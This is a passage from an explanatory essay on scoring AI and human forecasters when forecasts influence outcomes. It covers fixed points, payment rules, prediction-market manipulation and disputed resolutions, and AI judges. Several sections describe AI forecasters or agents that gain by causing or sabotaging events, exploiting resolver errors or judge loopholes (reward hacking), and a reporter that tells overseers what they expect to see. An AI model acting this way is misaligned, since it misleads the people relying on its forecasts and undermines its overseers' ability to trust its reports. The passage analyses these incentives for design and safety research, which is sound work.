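Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line functions like these and found that the bound is tight up to an influence of one half. A forecast can therefore be wrong by ten percentage points even when each point of change in the forecast moves the true chance by only a fifth of a point. The researchers also tested questions with five possible outcomes in 948 randomly generated worlds. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, averaged 0.10,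 with a median of 0.076. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.10 would be an error of seven percentage points. The error depended somewhat more on how lopsided the fixed point was than on how much influence the forecaster had.

These averages are probably a poor guide to the size of the error in practice. In each random world, what happened after a confident forecast of one outcome was completely unrelated to what happened after a confident forecast of another, which gives the forecaster far more power than most published forecasts have. The result for weak influence is more worrying because it doesn't require the forecaster to have that much power.

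### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired. The designer does this by choosing a scoring rule for which G′/G″ is small at every report. If G′(r) = e^(Kr), the ratio is always 1/K, so a large K makes it small. With an influence of 0.25, setting K to 25 keeps the error within one percentage point.

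The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the probability. With K = 25, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 65 times as much at a probability of 67% as at 50%, and about 270,000 times as much at 75% as at 25%. Training on this score would therefore do little to teach a model to distinguish 25% from 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

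The exponential rule also always favours a yes, so the newspaper's forecaster would report 21.3%, which would make the chance of a run 20.3%. A designer who knows that runs are bad can use the rule's mirror image, which gives a report of 18.7% and a 19.7% chance of a run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence. This rules out the approach for forecasting which of three candidates will win, and for a language model choosing among thousands of possible next words.

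*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount regardless of its accuracy, minus a fine if an audit finds that it misreported. The forecaster gains nothing by influencing the event, because its pay doesn't depend on the outcome. If the expected fine is zero for an honest report and grows with the size of a misreport, the forecaster can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly.

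Keeping the Brier score and adding the fine works less well. Suppose the chance of failing an audit is the square of the gap between the report and the honest answer. By Chan's formula, the fine must be seven times the largest possible Brier penalty to move the newspaper forecaster's report from 5% to 19%, and no finite fine moves it to 20%.

Fixed pay has substantial drawbacks. The auditor has to recognise that 5% was a misreport when the honest answer was 20%, which requires much of the knowledge the forecaster was meant to provide. Chan concedes that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one. Fixed pay also doesn't reward a forecaster for finding out more. Finally, Chan doubts that anyone can fine an algorithm, though this seems a smaller problem, since in training a fine is just a lower reward.

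Chan also treats the chance before anyone reads the forecast as the honest answer, and this can differ from the fixed point. In one of Chan's two models, confident forecasts push the chance back towards 50%, as when people stay at home because they think their candidate is sure to win. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, publishing that forecast lowers the chance to 64%. The audit would approve the forecast even though it is now 26 points too high.

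### When no single forecast is accurate

If the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one fixed point exists. But people often act on thresholds, which can make the true chance jump. Suppose a government orders a lockdown whenever the forecast chance of overcrowded hospitals is 50% or more, and the true chance is 10% with a lockdown and 80% without one. Any forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast makes it 80%, so no forecast can equal the true chance it produces.

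*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses conditional forecasts to make an accurate answer possible again. "10% with a lockdown and 80% without" is correct whatever the government reads, as long as the forecast affects hospitals only through the lockdown. Proper scoring rules still generally fail to elicit such an answer, as the steering in the previous section showed.

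The paper offers two fixes. The first relies on causal conditions under which a better score for the forecaster also means a better result for the person who acts on the forecast. The second scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from making it, which excludes the outcome's unpredictability.

Such an estimate is easy to calculate if the same forecast applies to two independent events with the same chance. If the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, coded 0 or 1, the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) averages exactly (r − f)². If the newspaper had printed one forecast for two similar banks in separate towns, the expected penalty would be zero for a report of 20% and 0.0127 for a report of 5%. The impossibility result for three or more outcomes doesn't rule this out, because it concerns scores based on a single observed outcome. The method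 doesn't help with a one-off event such as an election, which has no second outcome.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even a perfect fixed point may be harmful to publish. Take the patients from the previous section, of whom 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. Suppose their doctors give the care only to patients whose forecast risk of death is below 50%, because they consider the others beyond help. Forecasts of 90% and 20% would then both be accurate, because the doctors would withhold care after the first and provide it after the second. But far more patients would die if the forecaster published 90%.

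Both forecasts are exactly right, but the first has the better expected Brier score, so the forecaster has an incentive to give it even though it leads to more deaths. In the previous section, the forecaster had to lie about the extra care to get this result. Here it can get the same result truthfully, so checking its accuracy would not reveal anything wrong.

The forecaster has this choice whenever there are several fixed points. Under a symmetric rule such as the Brier or logarithmic score, it prefers the fixed point furthest from 50%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank run,

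f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The first and last tie under the Brier score, at 0.09, although one describes a fairly safe bank and the other a panic. If the forecaster is free to leave the fixed points, the tie disappears. Its best report is 100%, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and improves its expected score to 0.054. The logarithmic score also favours the panic, with a best report of about 97%.

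A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without being rewarded for choosing it. Suppose the newspaper prints 60% for many banks like the first one, finds that 30% of them suffer runs, and prints 30% next time. If it keeps correcting itself this way, its forecasts fall to 22.5%, then 20.6%, and settle at 20%. Each correction takes the last result as given, so the forecaster is never rewarded for influencing it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that procedures of this kind reach a fixed point when the forecast's influence is weak enough. They also show that prices in a prediction market come close to a fixed point if each trader is small. Zero-sum scoring can also remove the reward for making outcomes predictable, if the forecasters know the same things.

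None of these methods ensures that the fixed point is a good one. If the newspaper repeatedly corrects its forecast for the second bank, it ends up at 10% when it starts at 55%, and at 90% when it starts at 65%. Repeated correction seems safer than a forecaster that picks the panic because it scores well, but depositors are no better off if the first guess is too high. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a system only where there is a single fixed point and people find it acceptable.

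### Forecasters that can act

A forecaster that can act as well as publish doesn't need readers to react. Suppose it has reported r and receives w dollars for each point by which its Brier score improves. Raising the chance of a yes by δ then changes its expected pay by

w · δ · (2r − 1).

If a forecaster reports 90%, raising the chance of the event by ten percentage points increases its expected reward by 0.08w. The forecaster benefits from interfering if it can change the chance of the event, its reward depends on which outcome occurs, and the gain outweighs the downsides of interfering, including the risk of getting caught.

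Once a forecaster has reported 50%, the score gives it no incentive to influence the outcome, because 2r − 1 is zero. But a forecaster that plans ahead can arrange the outcome first and then predict it, and turning a coin flip into a certainty improves its expected score by 0.25. Every strictly proper rule creates some such incentive. The expected score from honest reporting is strictly convex in the outcome's probability, so from any uncertain starting point, at least one outcome would raise the score if made certain. The rule's designer can only influence which outcome the forecaster prefers.

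It is sometimes useful for forecasters to make their own predictions come true. Oka, Todo and colleagues, in *Predicting Own Action*, study people who collect information for a project and have to predict their own behaviour, such as when they will photograph a certain place. Paying them for accuracy gives them a reason to keep to their plans, which helps the project. Rewarding accuracy works badly for an AI agent that predicts whether its own code will pass a test, because the agent can get a perfect Brier score by forecasting 0% and submitting nothing.

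Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for payment rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the person who pays it. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might reward sabotage. The US Congress shut down a proposed terrorism market because of this concern, according to Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*.

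The previous section's rule for paying an adviser in shares has this property. Doubling its payout gives a bonus of one Brier point if there is no attack, minus the Brier score, so an honest forecaster that believes an attack has probability p expects (1 − p)². This falls as p rises, so the forecaster never gains by making an attack more likely. A smaller bonus is not enough, because a forecaster that already thinks an attack is nearly certain would still gain by making it completely certain. In the coding agent's case, the bonus is for passing the test. The prompt described in the first section uses an adjustment of exactly this size, since it subtracts a full point for a wrong answer.

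The bonus is expensive when there are many forecasters. If 100 of them receive $1,000 per Brier point, each needs a separate $1,000 bonus, because any of them might be able to cause an attack. The principal pays up to $100,000 if there is no attack. A market that starts at 50% and pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast would cost at most $250 in total. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, any mechanism that never rewards harm must, in the worst case, pay on the order of n times as much as one that sometimes rewards it.

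A market that pays traders for improving on the current forecast creates a much stronger temptation to cause the predicted event than a plain Brier score does. Suppose everybody puts the chance of an attack at 1%. A forecaster with a plain Brier score gains only 0.0099 by causing the attack and predicting it, since it would have scored well anyway. A trader paid for improving on the 1% forecast gains 0.98, about a hundred times as much.

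Shi and colleagues extend their results to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain and to forecasters with a limited range of actions. As with paying an adviser for good results, somebody still has to specify which outcomes are harmful, but this is manageable for outcomes such as an attack or a missed deadline.

### Traders who decide the outcome

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) tests whether traders on opposite sides of a market cancel each other out, using a model of employees who bet on whether their own project will meet its deadline. Those who bet on success work to bring it about, and those who bet against it work to prevent it. Part of this effort is wasted, and the rest usually doesn't cancel out.

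In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, each trader's incentive to interfere is proportional to the gap between the trader's belief and the market price. If two equally cautious traders give a project a 40% and a 15% chance of success, the price settles at about 25.5%. This leaves gaps of 14.5 and 10.5 points, so the optimist pushes harder and the project becomes more likely to succeed. With two such traders, the net push is always towards 50%, which makes the outcome less predictable, whereas a single forecaster tends to make it more predictable. They leave open how large the effect is in real companies.

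Traders may also cooperate. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse a market in which two people, Alice and Bob, trade one after the other and then each vote 0 or 1. The market's outcome is the average of the two votes. Alice and Bob each have some private evidence about the right answer. The setup resembles a market where students can trade on how they will rate a teacher.

If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice can end up colluding without communicating. Under the Brier score, with the market starting at 50%, Alice might move the price to 25% and vote 0. Bob then moves the price to zero and also votes 0. Alice stops at 25% because, if she went lower, Bob would earn more by voting 1 and moving the price to 50%. She earns three quarters of their joint profit. The final price is perfectly accurate, but they produced the outcome for the money, and Bob's evidence played no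 part in it.

The equilibrium changes if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market and vote honestly. Alice then has to predict his vote, and her price reveals what she expects. In Chakraborty and Das's examples with the logarithmic score, this happens only once the probability that Bob stays out reaches 83% or 96%, depending on how reliable the evidence is. In one example with the Brier score, the threshold is about 95%. Keeping people who can decide the outcome out of the market is therefore a better safeguard than hoping that some of them won't trade, although it excludes people who often know the most.

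Voting takes Alice and Bob no effort, which makes collusion easier. Di and colleagues study two employees who choose each week how hard to work on a project while also betting on its success. If hard work is a real burden or reward to them, within a certain range, they report honestly and work exactly as hard as they would have without the market, which may be not at all. If hard work is neither a burden nor a reward, they may slack and misreport. The proof uses the quadratic score and assumes that each employee expects the other to think only about the current round.

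Lower stakes also help, because the gain from interference is proportional to w. But Di and colleagues point out that limits on how much people can trade may stop them from revealing everything they know. An AI agent rewarded for accuracy could be closer to Alice and Bob than to the employees, because sending a thousand messages may take it almost no effort. Unless its developers penalize interference, even a small improvement in its score could be enough reason to interfere.

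## Can a forecaster profit from errors in how outcomes are recorded?

A forecaster can also improve its score without touching the event, by predicting the resolver's mistakes.

Let p be the true probability of the event. Suppose the resolver records a yes with probability a when the event didn't happen, and a no with probability b when it did. The recorded outcome is then a yes with probability

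g = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster's best report is g, the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened, rather than p, the probability that it will happen. If the resolver is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the best report for an event with a 1% chance of happening is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%.

| True probability | Best report with 5% errors each way | Best report if the resolver misses half of all yeses |
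|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 86% | 45% |

Recording errors in both directions do the most damage to forecasts of rare events. In the first row, an honest report of 1% is 4.9 percentage points from the best report. A report of 10%, ten times the true risk, is only 4.1 points away, so it gets a better expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the honest report's expected loss is 0.057 higher than the best report's, which is about the total expected loss from honestly forecasting a 1% event with perfect records.

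If the errors are random and occur at the same known rates on every question, they are easy to correct for. A reader can convert a forecast g of the recorded outcome into the probability of the event itself with p = (g − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the rate of false yeses and b the rate of false noes. With 5% errors of each kind, this turns 5.9% back into 1%. Or the scorer can adjust the record, counting a recorded yes as (1 − a)/(1 − a − b) and a recorded no as −a/(1 − a − b), which are 1.056 and −0.056 at the same error rates. The expected value of the adjusted outcome is p, so under the Brier score the forecaster again does best by reporting p. However, the adjustment is sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the scorer assumes 5% false yeses and the true rate is 4%, the best report for an event with a 1% probability drops to 0%.

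Bias that the forecaster can predict is harder to correct, because the error rates vary between questions in a way that the forecaster has learned and the scorer hasn't measured. No single adjustment works for all questions.

A forecaster that can influence the resolver can also cause the recording error itself. Changing the record benefits it as much as changing the event, which the previous section covered, and persuading a resolver could be much easier than causing a bank run.

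### How often AI resolvers are wrong

Bosse and colleagues, whose check of 100 rulings is described in the first section, automated the whole process. AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents added resolution criteria and rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later resolve it. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

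In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on every question, one with a different prompt from the other two. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a tiebreaker running Claude Opus 4.5. The system recorded 436 yeses, 1,058 noes and 5 voids.

Bosse and colleagues use the four errors in the expert's sample to estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. This estimate is far too imprecise for the adjustment above. The sample contained only one false yes and one false no, so the true rate of either error could be several times higher or lower than the rate in the sample.

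The errors also follow patterns. The Gemini agents on their own would have voided no questions, and all five voids came from the tiebreaker. The expert voided 3 of the 100, a rate that would give about 45 voids in the full set. Gemini also tended to rely on the short extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed that source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grant awards on its website between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within that period, and resolved the question on that basis. Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page, depending on its prompt.

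Resolvers can also miss events that nobody writes about. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they took the absence of search results as evidence that it hadn't happened. A forecaster trained on such rulings would learn to give lower probabilities to events that newspapers ignore. If the resolver misses half of the unreported events that occur, the forecaster scores best by reporting 20% for one with a 40% chance.

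A forecaster built on the same model as the resolver may make the same mistakes and score better because of them, even without any training. Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in this study, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If 2% of the rulings were wrong, and Gemini gave each wrong ruling a 90% chance while GPT-5 gave it 10%, those rulings alone would produce a gap of 0.016, slightly more than Gemini's lead. This is an extreme assumption, and Gemini made its forecasts from research that GPT-5 had gathered months before the rulings, so shared errors probably explain little of the lead. Having another developer's model make the rulings would be an easy way to check.

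Adding more resolvers improves accuracy only slightly if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three smaller language models the same web sources and asked them to settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence raised this only to 83.43%. Three resolvers that were each right 80% of the time and erred independently would reach about 90% by majority vote. Kota's models fell short of that because their errors were correlated, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. When the models debated, accuracy was about 76%, lower than that of any model alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading the others to abandon correct answers.

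Agreement between the models was more useful for identifying which answers might be wrong. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time. On the rest, the vote was right only about 71% of the time. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on harder material, 259 Polymarket questions whose answers traders had formally disputed. Polymarket leaves these disputes to UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders vote on the answer. The best model agreed with the final ruling 89.58% of the time and the worst 71.43%.

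| Study | Questions | Standard of comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 drawn at random from 1,499 | a careful ruling by an expert | 96% |
| Kota | 1,189 from Kalshi | Kalshi's own ruling | 83% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed on Polymarket | Polymarket's final ruling | 90% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differed. Bosse and colleagues had filtered out questions that looked hard to settle, and their agents could search the web freely, whereas Kota used weaker models and a fixed set of sources. The last row measures agreement with disputed rulings, which may themselves be wrong. The models in that row were also only told to ignore anything published after the ruling, so some may have seen the answer. But a forecaster is scored on agreement with the ruling, whether or not it is right. If a language model can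 predict about nine in ten disputed rulings, then a forecaster can too, including the wrong ones.

### Traders bet on the ruling

Prediction markets pay out on the recorded outcome, so a "yes" share pays $1 if the resolver rules yes, whether or not the event happened.

On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless somebody else posts a bond to dispute it. The first dispute restarts the process, and a second sends the question to UMA's voters. Disputes are uncommon. Nechepurenko's *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) reconstructed the blockchain record and found 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed answers, about 1%. A Polymarket spokeswoman quoted in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* said that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a vote. But Wen and colleagues put the total trading volume of events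 with disputes at $972 million by October 2025.

The dispute over Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of Bitcoin, shows the difference between what happened and how a market rules on it. Traders had bet about $301 million on whether Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1, the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm that held yes shares, reports that the price of a yes share then rose from 10 cents to about 80, but fell below one cent within seconds of Polymarket posting a note of "additional context" at 1 p.m. In the note, Polymarket said that confirmation after the deadline didn't count.

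The price had always been a forecast of the ruling. The note at 1 p.m. changed the likely ruling but nothing about the sale. UMA's voters then confirmed the "no" outcome with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

Whether the ruling was wrong depends on which rules apply. Under the original rules, the question was only whether Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline, and the main source was the company's own information. Traders on the other side argued that there was no public evidence of a sale at the deadline. Galaxy accepts that someone could hold this view in good faith, but points out that the original rules didn't require public evidence by then. The lopsided vote is weak evidence of who was right because, according to Galaxy, UMA's voters treat Polymarket's notes as binding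 and have never overruled one.

A forecaster that understood this would have accounted for the timing of the announcement. If it gave a sale a 10% chance and thought that 30% of such sales would become public only after the deadline, its best report would have been 7%. That figure would have been slightly too low for a reader who wanted to know whether Strategy would sell, even though the forecaster had made no mistake.

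Notes of this kind are fairly common. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators. Of those that could be matched to a request for a ruling, 83% came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer. Many of these may have been harmless, since a clarification can settle an ambiguity before it matters. But a forecaster that answered before the clarification is scored on a version of the question it didn't see.

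Sometimes the rules can't record what happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship had two declared winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's framework allowed only one "True". In other cases, the resolution depends on one word. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement was the "permanent" peace deal that the contract required.

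### Voters who have placed bets

Under token voting, the people who rule on a question may also have bet on it, a problem that better wording can't solve. A Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome. Barron's (2026) found a much higher share. People with live bets on the question took part in 36 of 50 randomly chosen votes, and in every case they voted in line with their bets.

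The large gap between one in five and 36 in 50 may come from how each newspaper matched voters to accounts. Voting in line with a bet also doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely reads the rules as favouring a yes will both buy yes shares and vote yes. But a system that can't distinguish sincere voters from those swayed by money offers little protection when the stakes are high.

UMA penalises voters in the minority, which is meant to make them vote honestly. This works if voters expect each other to vote for the truth. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, points out that a voter who expects the majority to be wrong does better by voting with it. Like the forecaster, the voter gains by predicting the ruling. When the survey was written, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the thirteen largest controlled over 65%, which was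 enough to pass a ruling.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. Someone proposed resolving it as yes although there was no qualifying agreement, and the process accepted the yes even after somebody else challenged it. About $7 million had been traded on the question. The paper also explains that such attacks can pay well because shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing once the true answer is obvious. At two cents each, $20,000 buys a million shares, which would be worth $1 million if the voters ruled the wrong way. Before the cost of influencing the vote, the attack is profitable on average if it has more than a 2% chance of working.

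### Pushing the price at the moment of measurement

A trader can also tamper with what the resolver measures. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would be at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. The contract settled on the price at a single moment, so anyone who held it could buy or sell Bitcoin just before the close to push the price in their favor.

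*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the launch, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. In the 6% of windows where the bet was still nearly even, and a small push could decide it, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas traders reacting to real news would have moved the price more permanently.

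Dai and colleagues then examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late flow, about 1,600 windows. When this flow went against a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identify 821 accounts as probable manipulators. These accounts gained $8.2 million in these windows over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million.

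The profit figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Dai and colleagues chose accounts that had gained in these windows, so the group probably includes some lucky traders, who would also be expected to break even elsewhere. A large late trade can also overturn a bet whatever its motive. The timing is more convincing, because the extra orders arrived with the new contract and were concentrated where they could decide the result. Innocent hedging is an unlikely explanation, because a trader whose bet is already nearly decided has almost nothing left to hedge. Fifteen-minute contracts, which settled in the same way, showed an increase of only about 7% and no reversal.

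On August 14, 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. After the change, the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. Large late trades against the favourite no longer won more often than in normal windows, and traders showed no sign of spreading their pushes over the whole minute instead.

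The original record was accurate in one sense, since Bitcoin did trade at that price for a few seconds. But hardly anyone who wants a forecast of Bitcoin's price cares about a price that lasts ten seconds. An AI forecaster that had access to a trading account and was scored on thousands of such questions would have the same opportunity.

### Better criteria and independent sources

More precise criteria would have prevented the Strategy dispute. Galaxy proposes fixing the criteria when the question opens and stating whether the event or its confirmation has to fall before the deadline. A question could also allow time for evidence to arrive, for example by accepting documents published within two weeks after the deadline about what happened before it. That would have helped with a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which was settled using the date shown on a government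 website. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* recounts that the president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website changed only on November 13, so traders who had predicted the right day lost their bets.

Careful wording cannot prevent every dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked whether each question had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events that unfold in unexpected ways rather than from visibly unclear rules. The models may have been poor at spotting loopholes, but the Strategy case fits this conclusion, since its rules also looked clear until the filing came out a day late.

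Using several sources protects against the failure of one of them, provided they are independent. Someone allegedly edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to win a bet that settled on that map, according to a16z crypto, and a second map would have made this harder. The five-minute Bitcoin contract already took its price from many exchanges, but that didn't prevent the pushes, because other traders quickly spread a price change on Binance to the other exchanges. News reports that copy one another have the same weakness, as do language models that make the same mistakes. In the FutureSearch study, two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on about 100. Varying the prompt therefore seems to add a little independence, and using a different developer's model or a different kind of evidence may add more.

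### Resolvers without a stake, and a route of appeal

The simplest protection against a biased vote is a resolver that gains nothing from either answer. Kalshi uses its own staff, with a committee for unclear cases, and Metaculus uses its administrators. This approach depends on the platform's honesty, and staff time limits how many questions it can handle. Galaxy suggests at least excluding voters who hold a position in the question. That is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous, because a person can vote from one account and bet from another.

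UMA restricted a different step in August 2025, when it approved a change that lets only whitelisted parties propose answers on Polymarket, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports. This should reduce careless errors, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. The change doesn't affect who votes when a dispute remains.

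Liu and colleagues propose adding an appeal. Voters would first have to commit money, and anyone who thought the vote was wrong could post a bond to have a trusted reviewer check it. If the reviewer overturned the ruling, the voters who supported it would lose their money, and part of it would compensate the traders they harmed. A question would go ahead only if the money needed to control the vote was at least as much as an attacker could gain from a false ruling. Under the present system, a corrupt vote might lower the price of UMA's token, but that loss does not depend on the size of the bet.

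Voters also need a reason to look at the evidence, which takes longer for some questions than for others. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, Liu and colleagues found that a total reward of about $120 per question was enough for 99% of the questions their system accepted, with less than $500 needed if checking was expensive. The proof assumes that the reviewer can tell which answer is correct. That seems realistic in the mineral deal case, but in the Strategy case a reviewer would have had to choose between two readings of the rules, and voters could have lost their money for an honest interpretation.

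For training an AI forecaster, random expert checks can do the work of an appeal. The scorer lets a cheap AI resolver rule on every question and has an expert check a random fraction π of them. On each checked question, it adds the following correction to the score:

(score under the expert's ruling − score under the AI's ruling) / π.

On average, the AI resolver's ruling cancels out of the score, leaving only the expert's. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting its true probability for the expert's ruling, even if the AI resolver has predictable biases or the forecaster has found a way to influence it. This holds only if the forecaster cannot influence the expert and does not know which questions will be checked.

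Combining the AI resolver's rulings with the checks is also more precise than using only the checked questions. In the audit example from the section on selective settlement, checking 5% of 1,000 questions gave a standard error of 0.036. If the AI resolver is wrong on 2% of questions, adding its rulings reduces the standard error to about 0.017. The expert in the FutureSearch study needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking 50 questions would take about 11 hours. However, corrections are rare and very large, up to 20 Brier points when 5% of questions are checked, so a training method that caps extreme rewards would remove much of the protection.

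### An AI judge chosen in advance

The political economist Andrew Hall, writing for the venture capital firm a16z crypto, proposes choosing an AI judge when the question is written. The question would specify the exact model version, the prompt and the sources the judge may consult, and a blockchain would store these details so that nobody could change them. Traders could inspect the judge before betting. The judge would own no shares, nobody could bribe it, and nobody would add notes of context after the event.

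Hall concedes that the judge will make mistakes and that someone could plant false stories in its sources, but argues that the judge only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its quirks. That standard is reasonable for a fair bet but poor for a forecast, because a predictable error moves the best report from p to g. If the judge is known to rule no whenever an event gets no press coverage, every good forecaster will report a lower probability, and a reader who doesn't know about the rule will be misled.

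Committing to one judge model also gives a forecaster plenty of time to study it. If the model is public, anyone can test it on thousands of past cases and learn where it makes mistakes. An AI forecaster trained on the judge's rulings learns about these mistakes without deliberately looking for them.

Language models trained against AI judges can learn to exploit such flaws. For example, work from 2025 and 2026 found that some judges accept nearly empty answers to maths problems, and that models trained against them can learn to give such answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether developers can predict which flaw a model will find first. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the model already gave that kind of bad answer by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Models exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges,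 and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone identified the right flaw in only 6 of those 12 runs.

Higher overall accuracy didn't always make a judge safer. Models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate judge in only one. They exploited judges only on hard problems, where a bad answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. These results come from a small model that Lyu and colleagues had first taught to produce some bad answers. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

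A forecaster that returns only a number has fewer ways to profit from errors in how outcomes are recorded. If the resolver never sees the forecast, as in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the forecaster can learn the resolver's habits only from its rulings. A forecaster that can publish text online is not limited in this way, because the resolver might later find that text in a search and treat it as evidence.

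Developers can use a fixed judge's predictability too. Before training, they can run it on questions with known answers and measure its error rates separately for obscure events, missing sources and late announcements. They can then leave out the kinds of questions the judge does badly on, or have a person resolve them. Keeping some of these test results secret makes it harder for others to learn the judge's weaknesses, but the forecaster can still learn them from the judge's rulings.

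## How can a forecaster be scored on claims nobody can check?

The repairs in the previous section all need someone who can rule reliably on at least a few questions. Some claims are ones that nobody can rule on, so even random audits by an expert don't help. Suppose a city imposes a night-time curfew and burglaries fall. Nobody can rerun the year without the curfew to see whether it caused the fall. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives other examples, such as forecasts about the distant future and judgements about whether a post is misinformation. An AI system may also know things that its overseers can't confirm, such as whether a long program contains a subtle bug.

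The obvious response is to ask people for their best judgement and treat that as the resolution.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain what can go wrong. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people judge from the predicted video whether the diamond is safe. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. A system that predicts the video correctly after such a plan presumably represents the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions, to reveal this information.

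"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares two reporters that could be asked whether a diamond is still in a vault filmed by a camera. The "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Wherever people judge the training videos correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score, so training on the score favors neither. If a later plan makes the video misleading, the direct translator might give a 2% chance that the diamond is still there, and the human simulator 97%.

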